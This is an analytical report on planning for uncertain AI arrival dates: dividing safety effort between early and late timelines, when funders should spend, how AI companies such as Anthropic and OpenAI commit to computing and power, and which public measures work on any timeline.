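
A funder with a budget to divide also has to consider that the first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. A simple model allows for this. Let *x* be the share of effort that goes to each arrival period, *p* the probability that AI arrives in that period, and *k* the leverage, meaning how much good a given percentage increase in effort would do if it did. The funder chooses the shares to maximise

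$$\sum_i p_i\,k_i \ln x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 1$$

If value grows with the logarithm of effort, each doubling of effort adds the same value, whether spending rises from $1 million to $2 million or from $10 million to $20 million. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, justifies this assumption for problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might take anywhere from ten to ten thousand researchers, each doubling has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it.

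A little extra effort on period *i* is worth *p*ᵢ*k*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ per unit. If that figure were higher for one period than for another, the funder could do better by moving money towards it. At the best division the figures are equal, which gives

$$x_i = \frac{p_i k_i}{\sum_j p_j k_j}$$

Each period's share of effort is proportional to its probability times its leverage. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20% and three times the leverage of late arrival. The products are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so early arrival gets 0.6/1.4, or 43% of the effort, and late arrival gets 57%. Probability alone would have given early arrival 20%, so the hedge is the additional 23 percentage points.

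If returns were constant, the funder should spend the whole budget on late arrival, because each dollar would earn 0.8 there and 0.6 on early arrival, however much had already gone to either. Still with constant returns, raising the leverage of early arrival from 3.9 to 4.1 would move the whole budget from late to early arrival. In the logarithmic model, the same change would raise the early share only from 49% to 51%.

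The argument for a mixture therefore depends on diminishing returns, which are likely across a whole field but barely noticeable to one small donor. The donor's best choice depends on what everyone else is funding. Suppose other funders already spend $60 million on early arrival and $30 million on late arrival, and a new funder has $10 million. The best division of the full $100 million would put $43 million on early arrival, which already has more than that, so the new funder should give everything to late-arrival work. Individuals can specialise in the same way, provided they don't all choose the same date.

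Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against early arrival. He thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against it, and may even be betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

### Which arrival date offers more leverage

The example's result is sensitive to its assumption of threefold leverage. With the same 20% probability, early arrival would get 20% of the effort if leverage were equal and 8% if late arrival had three times the leverage.

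People who favour working on early arrival point out that few others will have time to help if AI comes soon. They also know what conditions they would face. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies, the main techniques and the US president will probably be the same as now. By 2035, Ord suggests, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading companies, China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. A safety method or lobbying campaign that suits today's conditions may be useless by 2035.

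Ord had used similar reasoning in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project to argue for leaving some work until later. He described people as nearsighted about time. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that companies would have done the work anyway. He thought that specific research done immediately could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But work that helped a movement grow or corrected its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the effects compound. He also saw a reason to start early on research that has to proceed in stages, though he was less sure how much that mattered.

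He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth and direction, then turning to specific research. The median expert in the survey he relied on gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, so most of the risk seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. The decade he was planning for ended in 2024, and many forecasters now expect AI much sooner, so the same reasoning now favors direct work more than it did then.

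Cotton-Barratt replied that even a small chance of early arrival was a reason to do some direct work immediately, because nobody else would be able to do it later. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI arrived early, and that late arrival would eventually receive ten times as much work. If returns to work are logarithmic, these estimates make an extra unit of work on early arrival worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as one on late arrival.

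He also tried the opposite assumption, that present work is useful mainly because it attracts more work later. If effort on a problem grows exponentially, a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost when the solution is needed, so extra work achieves most where people have done least so far. His colleagues thought late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival, so the value of work on early arrival relative to late arrival was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this assumption, work on late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival.

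Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results, and estimates of the inputs varied widely. One colleague thought late arrival would receive only 1.4 times as much work in total, and another thought 30 times. Using 1.4 instead of ten lowers the first result from 3.3 to 0.46, which favours late arrival. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

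Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. An early date probably makes an AI takeover more likely, so there is more risk to reduce. A later date leaves more time for money, staff and knowledge to grow. Effective altruism, the movement behind much of the charitable funding for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Slower progress might also give funders a long period in which to pay for research by AI systems that people can still control.

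The note adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise turn out well. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a small group could seize power more easily in 2027. It also estimates that such a future would be worth 55–90% more with automation in 2035 than in 2045, when authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

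The authors think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, so they should concentrate on early arrival. Funders probably can't meet it, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and should aim nearer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should think more than ten years ahead. These are rough judgements. One author valued the 2035 future at 0.27 and the other at 0.068, on a scale where the best achievable future is 1, although they agreed more closely on how it compared with the other dates.

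Some critics of Ord accept that the distribution is broad but still want most people to work on early arrival. They argue that this work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival seldom helps much if AI comes early. Forethought partly agrees, since a research community formed for early arrival could move on to other problems. But that community could not make up for every delay. For example, a funder who waits until 2031 to support AI safety research in China cannot then buy the five years of trust and experience that an earlier start would have produced.

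### When to spend the money

Funders also have to decide how much of their money to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single funder who wants AGI to go well. A simplified version has three parts:

$$\dot M = rM - x, \qquad \dot R = x^{\eta}, \qquad U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(R(t)-R_0)}}\,dt$$

The funder's money, *M*, grows at the rate *r* and shrinks by the amount spent, *x*. Spending adds to a stock of safety research, *R*, with diminishing returns if *η* is below 1. The fraction in the last formula is the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t*. It stays low while there is little research, rises steeply around *R*₀ and then levels off, with *l* setting the steepness. Weighting it by *p*(*t*), the probability of arrival at each time, gives the overall chance of success, *U*. The full model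 also includes influence over AI developers, which becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, and a discount for other disasters that could make the work useless.

A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success. These are the approximate shares of capital that Cook and Corlouer's funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
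|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time, the funders in question were spending at most 3% a year. If advanced AI arrives late and the problem is hard, a funder can do little good at first and gains by letting the money grow until it can pay for enough research to matter. There is no time for the money to grow if AI arrives early.

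Most of the inputs were guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI and leaves out most research by other people, which the authors consider its biggest weakness when AGI arrives late. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used an earlier model, in which the best spending rate was no more than 5% a year even for early arrival. In both models, an earlier date calls for faster spending, but a funder could not safely rely on an exact percentage from either.

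Cook and Corlouer's model also left out one reason to spend sooner, the risk of losing savings. It assumed that unspent money would grow steadily. They estimated the wealth of the effective altruism community at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published.

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder would gain by correcting a mistaken forecast. He compared two distributions, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. If a funder went from being nearly certain of the later distribution to being nearly certain of the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, its chance of success would rise by about 40%, for example from 10% to 14%. The opposite correction would raise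 it by about 20%. But when the funder's confidence in either distribution changed by less than ten percentage points, a new spending plan made little or no difference. If that is right, a funder who already takes both possibilities seriously can ignore most small changes in the forecasts.

### Does the evidence justify so wide a range?

Disagreement among experts is a good reason for doubt only if a planner cannot tell who is more likely to be right. Some of the spread in published forecasts comes from different definitions and conditions, which a reader can correct for. Forecasts have also tended to move earlier. Ord reports that the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years, and that AI researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023. If a group has repeatedly brought its dates forward, a planner might reasonably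 expect it to do so again and give its late dates less weight now.

Ord can answer that forecasts have changed in both directions. Between 2023 and March 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later while Erdil moved his earlier, so each had given the other's view too little weight. A specialist who has studied the opposing arguments and found errors in them may still be justified in holding a narrower view. A ministry usually can't judge those arguments well enough to do the same, so Ord's advice suits ministries better than specialists.

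However, two officials with broad distributions can still disagree about how to divide the effort. Ord and Kokotajlo both had broad distributions in March, but Ord gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI fell within the same period. If effort on early arrival has three times the leverage of effort on late arrival, the hedging model gives early arrival 43% of the effort when its probability is 20% and 75% when its probability is 50%.

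Evidence since March has made early arrival more likely. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter and that better models and data had made it somewhat more confident. One of its forecasters explained that another year of evidence should normally narrow the range of likely arrival dates, but signs of slower progress could widen it by spreading the probability over many later years.

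The larger change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In March, Kokotajlo had given expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving before the presidential term ends in January 2029. The project's November forecast gave a similar capability a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a deadline about a year earlier, but assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a planner takes the middle of that range, 50%, and assigns a 30% chance to a slowdown that would rule out arrival before 2028, the overall probability of arrival by then is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

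This narrows the range for anyone who trusts the project's methods, but it does not yet show that experts in general agree more than they did. Ord still gave a median of 2038 in July, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring, but neither had seen METR's report. If their next forecasts move much closer to the AI Futures Project's, Ord's argument from lasting disagreement will be weaker.

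A planner who started from Ord's 20% in March has good reason to raise it. At 35%, with the same threefold leverage, the planner would put 62% of the effort into preparing for early arrival. The remaining 38% would still support some projects that need five or ten years, and a slowdown would give more of them time to finish.

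## Committing money to computing and power before demand is known

A company that sells AI has less room to start small and grow than a training programme for auditors does, because it must reserve data centres and chips one to two years before it can use them. In that time, its revenue may grow tenfold or stop growing. The electricity company that supplies the data centre has to commit even earlier.

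### How much to order

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who buys tomorrow's papers tonight. Unsold papers are worthless by the evening, but a customer who finds none left will buy elsewhere. Francis Edgeworth used the same reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals. The seller should order up to the point where

$$P(D \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

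Here *D* is demand, *q* is the order, *c*ᵤ is the cost of having one unit too few, and *c*ₒ is the cost of having one too many. The left side is the probability that demand is no higher than the order. Unlike minimax regret, using this rule requires probabilities.

Suppose an AI company pays $10 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing, used or not, and earns $30 billion a year from each gigawatt its customers use. (The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Each gigawatt ordered beyond demand costs the company $10 billion a year, and each gigawatt it falls short costs it $20 billion in lost profit. To maximise its expected profit, it should order the smallest amount that has at least a 20/30, or 67%, chance of covering demand. The company gives a 10% chance to demand of 2 gigawatts, 30% to 4, 40% to 8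 and 20% to 16. Any order from 4 gigawatts to just under 8 has a 40% chance of covering demand, and an order of 8 has an 80% chance, so the company should order 8.

There is a 60% chance that customers will want the eighth gigawatt, so on average it adds 0.6 × $20 billion − 0.4 × $10 billion = $8 billion. There is only a 20% chance that they will want a ninth, so on average it loses $4 billion.

The rule treats all dollars alike, which is a mistake for a company that could go bankrupt. Suppose this one has no savings and cannot borrow, so that any loss closes it and destroys $300 billion of future profit. These are its profits in billions of dollars:

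| Order | Demand 2 GW (10%) | Demand 4 GW (30%) | Demand 8 GW (40%) | Demand 16 GW (20%) | Average | Average after the cost of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GW | 0 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 GW | −20 | 40 | 160 | 160 | 106 | 76 |
| 16 GW | −100 | −40 | 80 | 320 | 74 | −46 |

The best order falls from 8 gigawatts to 6, the most the company can pay for if demand is only 2. The smaller order reduces average profit by $16 billion but ensures that the company survives. The company will also run short of capacity 60% of the time, so a shortage alone does not show that a cautious company ordered badly.

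Being able to rent extra capacity at short notice is another reason to order less. If the company could always rent a gigawatt for $16 billion, being one gigawatt short would cost it only the extra $6 billion. Leaving bankruptcy aside, the ratio would fall to 6/16, or 37.5%, and the order would fall to 4 gigawatts. But when demand is high everywhere, spare capacity is expensive and may not be available.

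### What Anthropic ordered

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a cautious rule for buying computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* (2025), he wanted to buy only as much as the company could pay for even in a 10th-percentile outcome, meaning one where the chance of a worse result was only 10%. He also accused unnamed competitors of "YOLOing", or betting everything on optimistic assumptions.

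In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But buying $1 trillion a year of computing for that date, he said, would bankrupt Anthropic if revenue came to only $800 billion, if growth arrived a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He had therefore bought enough computing for strong growth, but less than the tenfold trend would require.

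Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, thought this was inconsistent. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two, and Patel argued that it would repay almost any investment. If existing firms were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei answered that more computing brings diminishing returns in research, and that customers take time to adopt even very good AI. His answer is sound but limited. A company cannot work out from a forecast of capability when revenue will arrive, and it has to pay its lenders in the meantime. For the same reason, outsiders cannot infer a company's private timeline from the size of its orders.

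Revenue then grew even faster than the trend he had declined to buy compute for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. Tenfold annual growth would have taken it to less than $24 billion by then.

These figures are run rates, which multiply a recent month or so of revenue up to a full year. Booked revenue, the amount a company has actually earned over a period, is much lower when sales are growing fast. Anthropic booked only $4.59 billion in the whole of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), about half its run rate at the end of that year. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in November, some of them by subtraction:

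| Quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

Amodei had told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because customers use more of its data centre capacity and leave less for research. The second quarter fits this account, since Anthropic had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier and its costs barely rose when sales jumped. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

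In the third quarter, Anthropic bought short-term computing to cover a shortfall. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts. That was half its computing bill for the quarter. If the short-term price was twice the long-term one, which is only a guess, Anthropic would have saved $2.5 billion by foreseeing its needs and buying the same computing under multi-year contracts.

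The headline of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the quarter's loss to spending on short-term compute. But Anthropic also blamed a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Ordering too little compute had reduced its profits without endangering the company, which is roughly what a cautious rule should achieve.

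Anthropic may have lost customers as well. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that large customers were moving staff to their own tools, companies were limiting what their engineers spent on AI, and daily use of OpenAI's rival programming tool had risen tenfold since early August. A shortage of capacity and weaker demand would both slow growth, but a shortage is a reason to order more computing capacity, while weaker demand is a reason to order less.

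Anthropic has since ordered far more. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June. Its total commitments, including leases, had reached $895.4 billion when it amended its filing in November. About $70 billion of that total is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and some payments are due as late as 2045.

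Anthropic has committed to spending much more on computing than its customers have committed to spending with Anthropic. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whatever they do. Anthropic has tried to move business customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend in exchange for lower prices.

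Anthropic has not published its range of forecasts, so it is impossible to check whether it could still pay in a 10th-percentile outcome. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, and the share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That comfortably covers the next year, but paying in later years depends on growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, while four quarters like the third would bring in only $68 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company could easily pay if revenue keeps growing exponentially but could struggle if demand for its programming tools is close to saturation.

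### OpenAI's larger plans

OpenAI planned on a larger scale than Anthropic from the start. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected annual revenue to reach a run rate of just over $20 billion by the end of the year, so the commitments were about 70 times that rate. Anthropic's minimum commitments at the end of 2025 were about six times its own run rate.

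The comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of the agreements behind OpenAI's total were only statements of intent. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but eventually bought a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing. By July it had raised that target, but reports differ on the amount. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives $750 billion by 2030, while *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation that gives $856 billion. A planner needs to know how much of any such total the company has signed for and how much it could still drop.

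Anthropic's $895.4 billion is now slightly larger than either figure, but Anthropic will pay it over a much longer period. If OpenAI spread $750 billion evenly over 2026 to 2030, it would spend $150 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic owes over the next 12 months.

OpenAI also has a smaller financial cushion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI booked $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Anthropic, by contrast, had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. If demand disappoints, OpenAI will need new money from investors when they have least reason to provide it.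 It will benefit if demand keeps surging, because it will already have capacity that more cautious rivals must rent at a premium.

### Moving the risk to someone else

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion, several times its annual revenue, in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised to pay for this infrastructure, and they raised much of it before Anthropic's sales surged.

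The largest part pays for chips. A company set up for this one transaction is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors, buying more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loan, and if Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the chips. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so they never lend much before the chips securing the loan are delivered.

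Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed lenders accept 5.75% interest. Those who lent the other $4.5 billion get 8.5%, partly because they have no guarantee and partly because they are repaid last. The guarantee is therefore worth at most the difference, 2.75 percentage points, to lenders.

If Anthropic defaulted with the whole loan outstanding and the chips sold for $12 billion, that money would go to the guaranteed lenders. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion, and the other lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. This is vendor finance, in which a supplier uses its own credit to help a customer buy its products. Broadcom makes a sale without lending money upfront, but it could lose billions later.

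The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to fund the work needed to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack has taken a ten-year lease. The lenders still charge 7.75% interest, which suggests they see a real chance of delay or default.

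Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for leading AI companies. There is good evidence of this for Anthropic in early 2026, when lenders accepted some of its risk without any guarantee, but less evidence that it would hold in a downturn. Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak everywhere, and used AI chips would then sell for very little. Broadcom's sales would probably be falling at the same time. Google's guarantee should hold up better because Google has other large businesses.

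Guarantors can also change their minds before a contract is final. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia cut a planned guarantee for OpenAI from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. In October Elon Musk claimed that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend entirely on AI data centres. Musk is not a neutral source, because his company SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and competes with such companies. But Anthropic now also warns investors that its suppliers may deliver late, or not at all, if they cannot raise money. About $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or include a right to terminate. A buyer that has passed the financial risk to its suppliers may therefore still end up short of computing.

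The suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon were among the buyers of another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. If Anthropic fails, some of them will lose a customer, an investment and whatever they have guaranteed at the same time.

### Electricity for customers who may not come

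Power takes longer to arrange than chips. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that companies can build a data centre in two to three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years. The grid company must therefore start work on the line before the AI company knows how many chips it will want.

The IEA did not rely on one forecast. It gave four cases for the electricity that the world's data centres would use in 2035, compared with about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024:

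| Case | What happens | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly, and local bottlenecks delay construction | About 700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Demand for AI is as strong as in the base case, but chips, software and buildings use less power | About 970 TWh |
| Base | Current trends and policies continue | About 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and the industry overcomes the bottlenecks | More than 1,700 TWh |

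The gap between the highest and lowest cases is more than twice the electricity data centres used in 2024. Their use grows by about 70% even in Headwinds, so some expansion is worth planning for in all four cases. But a single utility cannot tell from a world total which towns will get data centres. The IEA also wrote these cases before demand for Anthropic's models surged, which is a reason to test plans against a case with higher demand than Lift-Off.

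Developers' requests for grid connections are a poor guide to future demand, though utilities have tried to use them that way. A developer that wants one data centre may apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Others apply without a customer, hoping to sell the site. If ten developers each want one data centre and apply to three utilities, the utilities will count 30 data centres between them when only ten are needed. By late 2025, large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand was about 85.5 gigawatts.

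Texas responded in June 2025 with a law requiring anyone who wants to connect 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. These requirements discourage the most casual applications, but a developer with a project worth billions of dollars can easily afford $100,000 to keep a second site in reserve.

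In July 2025, Ohio's regulator ruled that new data centres above 25 megawatts in the territory of AEP Ohio, a local network company, must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years in which the customer can build up its use, and a developer who cancels owes an exit fee. After the ruling, the requests AEP Ohio was considering fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. The size of the drop suggests that many requests were speculative, though some developers may have moved real projects to states with easier terms.

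*Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users. In February, Anthropic had promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to use less power during peak demand. It was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

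### Who pays for a wrong guess

Commitments get longer at each step away from the AI's users. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has leased chips for five years, Fluidstack has leased a building for ten, and an Ohio data centre may owe network charges for 12. The power lines and power stations that supply data centres can last for 30 or 40 years, and their owners expect to recover the cost over much of that time. Each party bears the risk for the years after its customer's commitment ends and before its own does.

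If the industry builds too much, the AI company pays first, then its shareholders, guarantors and lenders. Once the data centre's contract ends or its owner goes bankrupt, a regulated utility will usually ask to recover the remaining cost from its other customers. Households could then be paying in 2045 for a line that served a data centre for six years. Large deposits and long-term minimum payments reduce this risk, but they favour rich companies over smaller competitors, which cannot lock up so much money.

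Building too little hurts different people from building too much. AI companies turn customers away, pay more for short-term capacity, or do less research. Businesses that would have used the AI have to wait. If regulators let data centres connect before there is enough power for everyone, other electricity users can also face higher prices and have less spare power for a cold winter. People who want AI to advance more slowly may see a computing shortage as a benefit, but they would still have to persuade the households paying higher bills.

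A regulator using the newsvendor rule should ask whose costs it is counting. An AI company that earns $20 billion from a gigawatt it uses and loses $10 billion on one it doesn't use will want the utility to build ample capacity. A household gets very little of the $20 billion and may have to cover part of the loss. If the company pays for its unused capacity, its request is better evidence of what it expects to need.

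### The value of waiting

A planner who can postpone part of a decision may do better than one who only picks the right quantity. The economist Stewart Myers introduced the term "real option" in 1977 for the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Like an option to buy shares, a real option is worth more when the future is more uncertain, because the holder can take the gains and avoid many of the losses.

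Suppose a data centre costs $9 billion and will be worth $16 billion if demand is strong and $4 billion if it is weak, with equal probability. Building now is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 − 9 = $1 billion on average. Suppose the developer can instead spend $1 billion on land and a grid connection, wait a year to see what demand is like, and build only if it is strong. Ignoring interest, this is worth 0.5 × (16 − 9) − 1 = $2.5 billion on average. The extra $1.5 billion comes from not building at a loss when demand is weak.

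Delay can also destroy this value. If rivals sign up customers during the year and the data centre is then worth only $12 billion when demand is strong, waiting is worth 0.5 × (12 − 9) − 1 = $0.5 billion, and the developer should build now. Waiting is also a mistake if the developer learns nothing during the year, because it then faces the same gamble after spending another $1 billion. A developer that saves the $1 billion by not reserving a connection may lose the option to build when demand proves strong, because the next connection could be several years away.

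It makes sense to commit early to things that are inexpensive but take a long time to obtain, and to put off buying expensive things that can be obtained quickly. Anthropic is trying to do this with what it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures data centre space early but, as Cape Fear Advisors report, delays ordering chips until it knows more about its needs. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so delaying their purchase saves more than delaying a building would. The plan works only if chip makers have chips available when Anthropic is ready to buy.

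Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is another kind of option. The price is high, about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, which protects it if demand is weak. SpaceX can end the contract on the same terms. If demand for computing is still strong, SpaceX might find a customer who will pay more, and Anthropic could lose the capacity before its cheaper long-term supply arrives.

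Grid queues grew so long partly because a place in them was a real option that cost almost nothing. Developers took as many places as they could, based on optimistic forecasts that also attracted investors. A utility that charges for reserved capacity puts a price on that option, and a government can do the same with the land and permits it controls. It can prepare a site and approve a transmission route years in advance, for a small fraction of the full cost, and delay construction until a customer agrees to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

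## Public measures that work on any timeline and those that depend on one

A government that prepares a data-centre site but delays construction pays a small sum now so that it can act faster later. It can treat staff, rules and benefits in much the same way, putting some in place early and keeping others in reserve. It should choose which to start with based partly on how useful each would be if AI arrived early, arrived late or stopped improving.

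### Sorting measures by timeline

Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their report, divide public measures by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Robust measures are worth having whether it arrives in 2030, arrives in 2050 or comes from a method quite unlike today's. For governments, these include technical experts on staff, the ability to evaluate AI systems, a way of tracking what AI can do, and international forums. All of these help a government understand AI and respond to it, whatever its design.

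Timeline-contingent measures make sense only if AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, depend on early arrival, while waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on late arrival. Sarma and colleagues want governments that use such measures to state the assumption behind each one and to reconsider it as evidence comes in.

A robust measure is useless if it is not ready in time. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready before AI arrived, so they would start immediately with whatever a government can do quickly. The table compares how a few measures, including the ministry's five-year programme for auditors, would fare in three futures. These judgements are rough because much depends on how large and how well run each measure is.

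| Measure | AI arrives before 2030 | AI arrives after 2040 | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government team that tests AI models | Valuable if it starts work in time | Valuable if it keeps its skills up to date | Still has today's models to test |
| Strict safety requirements for new models | Could prevent serious harm | Burden developers for years before the main danger appears | Mostly a burden |
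| A five-year programme for auditors | Too late | Useful | Useful on a smaller scale |
| Waiting for job losses before planning any help | Leaves workers without support | Saves money and allows better targeting | Saves money |
| A faster system for paying unemployment benefits | Urgently needed | Useful in recessions until then | Useful in recessions |

### What kind of evidence to wait for

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security policy on what models have been shown to do, because a model can be dangerous before it goes on sale. Officials therefore need access to the most advanced models before release, and staff who know how to test them. Officials also have to judge whether a new ability changes much in practice, because an attacker may still face other obstacles. Sarma and colleagues would plan security around the shortest plausible timeline, since they think hiring testers too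 soon does far less harm than missing a dangerous capability.

Sarma and colleagues would keep support for research and innovation steady regardless of forecasts. Research programmes and skilled people take years to develop, and a government that repeatedly stops and restarts funding wastes much of what it has spent. But this support includes computing infrastructure, and whether a public data centre pays off depends heavily on when demand arrives. They also treat American leadership in AI as a goal. Someone who thinks fast progress is the main danger would not want a government to speed it up on any timeline. Public money for testing methods is easier to defend to both sides.

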